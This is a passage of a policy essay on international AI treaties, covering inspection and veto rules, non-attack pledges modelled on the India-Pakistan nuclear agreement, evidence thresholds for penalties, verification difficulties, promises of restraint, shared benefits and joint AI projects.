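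The problem is worse if a founding member hosts the suspected cluster. Suppose China suspects the United States of running a secret project. Under the book's majority rule, the council could order an inspection over American objections, and inspectors would expect to enter the site within 24 hours. The United States might refuse entry or withdraw from the treaty, as the Soviet Union would probably have done under Baruch's plan. Under the report's unanimity rule, the United States could block both the inspection and any finding against it.

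The drafters expect each superpower to rely on its own intelligence service as well as the treaty's inspectors, so China would still have its own intelligence if the council were deadlocked. But it couldn't then test its suspicions by inspection, and the treaty would let it attack without a vote. If it did attack, it could veto any finding that it had been wrong.

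## Treaty features that lower the risk of war

A lagging state considering an attack on a rival's AI project has to judge how much it will lose if the project succeeds, how sure it is of that loss, what an attack would achieve, and how much harm it would suffer from attacking. An AI agreement can change all of these, but a measure that improves one can worsen another.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to discourage such an attack into three strategies. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack achieves little, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rival and reward it for keeping the peace. Protection and threats make attacking less attractive, but reassurance, which makes peace look better, matters more to a state that attacks out of desperation.

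### Protection and punishment

Protection includes thicker walls, decoys, air defences and spare capacity. The owner pays for it in advance, whatever the rival does, and an attacker can look for whatever the owner left exposed. A bombproof data centre is of little use if its transformers are unprotected. Mueller adds that protection deters only if attacking costs something. If an attacker values success at 100 and has a 1% chance of achieving it, any attempt that costs less than 1 is worthwhile. Protection should therefore deter missile strikes better than hacking, which can be very cheap.

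A strong military power can more easily threaten punishment, because it already has the forces. But punishment in kind would not work well against a lagging state, which has little AI industry to lose. The victim would have to hit something else, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would do so over limited sabotage. The victim also has to know who attacked. Mueller counts better ways of identifying attackers among the few measures with no obvious drawback, so a treaty could usefully set up a joint body for its members to investigate suspected sabotage. Members would have to let foreign experts examine damaged systems. They may refuse, but that would at least weaken their case for retaliating.

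Hardening is more difficult to fit into a treaty. A data centre under a mountain is a poor target for a raid, but a rival may suspect that its owner is preparing for dominance and wants to prevent interference. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues would leave AI projects exposed. Mueller accepts that a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals, but he thinks most protective measures alarm rivals less than weapons do, because things like backup generators can't be used to attack anyone.

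A treaty could reduce this conflict by requiring a state to announce a hardened site before it starts digging and to admit inspectors before it installs chips. The rival could no longer destroy the site but would know what was in it.

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It combines promises of restraint, better intelligence about rivals, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which he extends to power grids, hospitals and disaster recovery. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, and bombing a rival's data centres would not help with those.

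Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If both governments did this, these aims would conflict, because each would be trying to see what the other was hiding. Under a treaty, they could stop hiding their infrastructure and instead protect it by duplicating and hardening it, because a rival can count spare data centres without being able to destroy them all.

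Frelinger and Mueller's proposed strategy, *AGI Rideout*, also relies on resilience, and adds new ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out and to keep leaders' options open, rather than to win or slow the race. They wrote it for the United States, but a lagging state could benefit more from it. If such a state can keep its submarines hidden and its command systems working against a rival's best AI, it has less to lose from falling behind. A treaty that limits AI should therefore leave members free to improve these defences.

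The main objection to resilience remains that it shields a project about to escape its makers' control. A partial answer is to have each developer rehearse a complete shutdown in front of inspectors, to show that the owner can switch the system off. This would help if the owner shared its neighbours' alarm, but not if it refused to believe that anything was wrong.

### Pledges not to attack

The pledge that Mazarr wants from the United States and China has a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear sites. The three-article *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 1988) requires each country to refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in" any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations, including reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each must also tell the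 other the latitude and longitude of its installations.

The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* traces Pakistan's interest in the agreement to Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak and Pakistani fears of a similar raid on Kahuta. India feared that Pakistan would use its new American F-16s against Indian reactors. Rajiv Gandhi reportedly proposed a pact in 1985, and a huge Indian army exercise in 1986 and 1987 may have made the pact more urgent.

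India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations through several crises. The January 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), and came less than eight months after four days of fighting between the two countries. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other’s nuclear installations* reports that both have kept the pact through periods of armed conflict.

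India and Pakistan have not kept all their agreements so well. In September 2026, after a Pakistani warship and an Indian one collided, India accused the Pakistani ship of breaching a separate 1991 military agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). That agreement requires the two countries' warships to stay at least three nautical miles apart and requires advance notice of major exercises. Naval crews can break a distance rule through a few minutes of carelessness, whereas a government has to decide deliberately to bomb a reactor.

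The main objection, made by Dalton (2017) in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, is that the pact is merely symbolic. Nobody verifies the lists, and Indian and Pakistani analysts believe they are incomplete. Some suggest that each side leaves out an enrichment plant. Neither government would reveal where it stores its warheads, and Dalton expects those sites to be targets in an escalating war whether or not the agreement covers them.

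The Stanley Center replies that the agreement has lasted because it is narrow and its aims are modest. This is a fair defence of its durability, but it doesn't prove that the agreement prevented any attacks, since fear of retaliation and fallout might have prevented them anyway. A more certain benefit is that pilots and planners know which places to avoid, so an accidental hit is less likely.

A similar pledge for AI could protect only the data centres that a state had listed and opened to inspection, which would give the state a reason to list them. Listing would reveal little, because satellites can already find the largest sites. The pledge would also have to define damage. Hacking that destroyed a cooling system would clearly count, but it is less clear whether corrupting a training run would, since that breaks no equipment. The pledge would conflict with a clause like Article XII of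 MIRI's draft, which lets each member attack on its own judgement, unless that clause excluded the listed sites.

A larger difficulty is that India and Pakistan both had something to protect, whereas a lagging state with few data centres would give up a threat and get almost nothing in return. The leading state could offer a different promise, such as never to use AI against the lagging state's nuclear command systems. For Russia, that might be worth more than the safety of its data centres.

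### What a positive test means

Inspections affect how sure a lagging state is that its rival is cheating. They help only if everyone understands how often a test will be wrong. Suppose that inspectors examine 1,000 suspected sites, of which 2% hide a forbidden project. Their test detects 90% of the sites that hide one but also wrongly flags 5% of the sites that don't.

| | Sites | Flagged once | Flagged by a second independent test |
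|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Innocent | 980 | 49 | 2.45 |
| Chance that a flagged site is guilty | | 27% | 87% |

After one test, nearly three-quarters of the flagged sites are innocent, much as most alarms were false in the earlier intelligence agency example. A second positive result makes a site more likely to be guilty than innocent, and a third would raise the chance of guilt to about 99%. If the second test instead clears a flagged site, the chance of guilt falls to about 4%.

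A second test could decide whether a lagging state attacks. In the earlier example of the commitment problem, a state that expected a war to do it little harm would fight if it thought the chance of the worst outcome was above 7%. For such a state, a single flag is enough to justify an attack unless a second test comes back clean. Inspectors should therefore arrange the second test before the first result becomes public, or at least within days.

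The tests must also be independent. If both measure electricity use, for example, half of the innocent sites that fail the first test might fail the second for the same harmless reason. Then 24.5 innocent sites would remain, and a site flagged twice would be guilty only about 40% of the time. A better second test would use different evidence, such as chip sales records or interviews with staff.

### How much evidence each penalty needs

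Let *P* be the chance that a flagged site is guilty. A penalty does some good, *B*, if the site is guilty and some harm, *H*, if it is innocent. The penalty is worth imposing when *P* × *B* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *H*, which means

*P* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence should come first. With some illustrative values for *H* and *B*, the rule gives this ladder:

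| Step | Harm if innocent, compared with good if guilty | Chance of guilt needed | Positive tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | One-twentieth | 5% | One |
| Inspect the site | A quarter | 20% | One |
| Stop chip deliveries | Equal | 50% | Two |
| Impose a broad embargo | Four times | 80% | Two |
| Disable the hardware | 49 times | 98% | Three |

For a military strike, *B* has to include the risk of starting a war, which exists even if the site is violating the treaty. Against a nuclear-armed state, that risk may outweigh everything the strike could achieve. If it does, *B* is negative, and no amount of evidence of a violation justifies the strike.

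A cheat could keep working while inspectors carried out further tests. Inspectors would also catch only 81% of guilty sites if two positive tests were required, and 73% if three were. But the early steps would make cheating harder, since inspectors would be inside the building after the first flag. Sites that passed a later test could also stay under closer observation for a year or two. Members could require less evidence for a project that seemed days from completion, though this would need a definition that a frightened government couldn't stretch.

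Evidence rules don't help if a veto blocks the penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem. Any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted by a deadline to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result.

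Patell and Guest observe that an automatic penalty can turn a false alarm into a disaster if nothing can interrupt it, but that a way to interrupt it may let a powerful state escape punishment. A sensible compromise would make only reversible penalties automatic, such as a pause in chip deliveries, and require two positive tests before the countdown to a penalty begins.

### The dead zone

Inspectors need to be able to check compliance with an agreement without learning too much else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar that outsiders can't tell them apart without close inspection. It is also so deeply embedded in companies and armed forces that close inspection would expose their secrets.

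AI is harder to inspect than nuclear power, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's military or economy. To check what an AI model can do, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how an army uses it. A rival could use this knowledge to copy the model or to find weaknesses in the weapons that depend on it. A state may therefore refuse inspection even if it is complying with the treaty, and other states will suspect it of a violation.

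The argument is strongest against treaties that limit what AI can do. Inspectors would need less access to verify a cap on the number of chips at a site, though they could miss a better training method that needed fewer chips. This kind of treaty provides less certainty, but governments might accept the inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, without restricting AI development. They point out that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets were still above ground. Governments made these choices for other reasons, but the difference also made the weapons easier to recognise.

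For AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would put digital watermarks in military systems, build them on separate hardware or networks, and keep records of how they reach decisions. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to get military AI or security guarantees. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports. The group kept India from buying sensitive technology until India won an exemption in 2008.

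Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could buy only from firms that met the standards. The American chemical industry accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

A serious limitation of the cartel, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that members will cheat if a secret lead would last long or bring a large advantage. Their plan assumes that the leading powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that none will gain a decisive advantage by getting there first. A lagging state that considers a preventive attack believes that a rival will get there well before it and gain such an advantage. The lagging state would also be outside the cartel, while the strongest countries wrote the rules for everyone else.

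Clearer labels on military AI systems might prevent some wars over misunderstandings, because a rival that can recognise a military system has less reason to treat every commercial data centre as a weapons laboratory. Labels would be useful alongside a limit on frontier training, but they can't replace one if the danger comes from an unlabelled civilian model.

### Promises of restraint

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not destroy them even if it could. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and acknowledge that it is hard. But they argue that a promise doesn't have to be perfect, because a rival will usually be unsure about several things at once.

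Suppose a lagging state would lose 100 if the leading state crushed it and 20 in a war to prevent this. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 20%. Say it sees a 50% chance that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage, a 60% chance that the leading state will gain that advantage, and an 80% chance that the leading state would then use it to crush others. The product is 24%, so the lagging state attacks. If credible promises lower the 80% to 50%, the chance of being crushed falls to 15% and the lagging state stays at peace. If it were certain that AI can deliver the advantage and that the leading state will gain it, the promises would have to lower the 80% to below 20%.

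Promises between states become less reliable when the balance of power shifts, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A leading state that could gain *V* by dominating its rivals will keep its word only if it would lose at least *V* by breaking it. The threat of a damaged reputation or a large fine may be enough today, but *V* could become enormous once the state has superintelligence, and a state that powerful might no longer care what others think of it.

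They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a state's leader or that leader's aims change. An American president may sincerely intend to respect China's sovereignty but cannot guarantee that the next president will. The same president might also want different things after gaining more power than any government has ever had.

Costly signals are meant to show that a promise is sincere, but the leading state proves little by spending a lot of money to appear peaceful. An aggressive government would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is ready. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise works better. For example, the leading state could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and accept that the host will seize or destroy them if the leading state attacks.

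This arrangement resembles a deposit, but it avoids the question of when to return the money because the owner can use the chips the whole time. Like Forethought's kill switches, it doesn't stop the owner from building other data centres at home. The owner might also try to recapture the chips by force. The host could destroy them first if it noticed in time, so an aggressor would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

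Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. For instance, AI systems might lack the ability to design certain weapons, or might refuse to help overpower another country even if their own government asked. If this worked, a rival wouldn't have to trust anyone's intentions.

Several problems stand in the way:

- Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
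- Rivals would need proof that no hidden system lacked the safeguard.
- A system that won't plan an attack might still invent something that others could use in one.
- Each system would have to pass the safeguard on to the systems it helped build.

A safeguard that nobody could remove would also be dangerous if it contained a mistake. Weapons might be easier to restrict than AI systems. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace only has to detect its location, although the rival would still have to check that the missile's owner had no other missiles.

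Governments could take some smaller steps now. The US Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, so that breaking a promise not to strike first would involve more people and cause a bigger scandal. The requirement would need to cover short operations. A 2014 bill applied only to combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over within hours. Mueller adds that the leading state should avoid overselling what AGI will do for its armed forces, though governments have limited control over this because companies seeking investment have an incentive to exaggerate.

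Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of reassuring adversaries is to spare the United States a very damaging war. This is their answer to Americans who will object that reassurance is a concession. They concede that in the hardest case, where a rival is sure it will be overpowered, only a mix of strong policies and technical breakthroughs might make the promise believable. A promise that held for a few years could still be worth having if the rival expected to catch up by then.

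### Shared benefits and a voice for lagging states

A treaty can reduce a lagging state's expected loss more directly by giving it part of the gains from AI. In the earlier example, a state that expected a war to do it harm equal to two years' worth of the stakes needed a future share of about 28% to stay at peace if its rival offered nothing extra in the first year. If AI would leave it with 5%, shared benefits would have to make up the remaining 23 or so percentage points.

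Rewards could be medicines, access to supervised AI services, or shares in AI companies. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the recipient behaves well. A single large reward gives the recipient no reason to comply afterwards.

A leading state that shares the benefits of AI to avoid an attack can stop once it no longer fears one. Mueller warns that sharing technology also makes the recipient better able to attack. A treaty could partly address both problems by placing some of the shared computing capacity in lagging states, under inspection. Those states could use it for their own hospitals and factories, and they would keep it if the leading state broke the treaty. They would still depend on the leading state for new chips, so the protection would fade as the old ones became obsolete.

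Lagging states also need some say in how a treaty works. MIRI's revised draft initially gives council seats only to the United States and China, which would leave Russia or India relying on decisions two rivals had made between themselves. More seats would let such states see the evidence and argue about it before making threats.

Giving more members a veto could paralyse a council, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, which the executive council can stop only by a three-quarters majority. No member has ever used this right, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing. An AI treaty could make such inspections more routine by choosing some sites at random, so that no member had to accuse another.

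### Joint projects

States could also build the most advanced systems together. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short post on a discussion forum, argues for a shared programme under multilateral oversight. According to the post, people may recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, so rivals will be tempted to strike too early. If they all join the project, none has to guess how far the others have got.

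The post also assumes that the economic gains would be similar whether states worked together or alone. That may be true for the world as a whole, but a government that hopes to dominate its rivals doesn't want an equal share. Fear of a shared danger, such as losing control of AI, might change its mind. In Root's models, players without such a fear sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

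A member could still use what it learned from the joint project in a secret one of its own, or seize the part of the joint project on its territory. The planners of 1946 counted on a year's warning if a state seized nuclear plants, but a state that seized a data centre might have the finished model within minutes.

Members could encrypt the model and divide the key among several countries, so that none could run it alone. They could also build the joint project's data centres in different regions and let every member monitor them. These precautions would slow theft, but engineers would still remember what they had learned. The project would therefore work best alongside limits on chips outside it, so that a member who left with that knowledge would lack the hardware to use it.

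Countries outside the project might fear it more than they feared any single state, because all the strongest powers would be on the same side. Mueller suggests in a footnote that even a group without China might reassure China if China expected America's allies to restrain the United States. That depends on the allies having a real veto over how the project's systems are used. Without one, China would see the project as an American one with more money and data centres.
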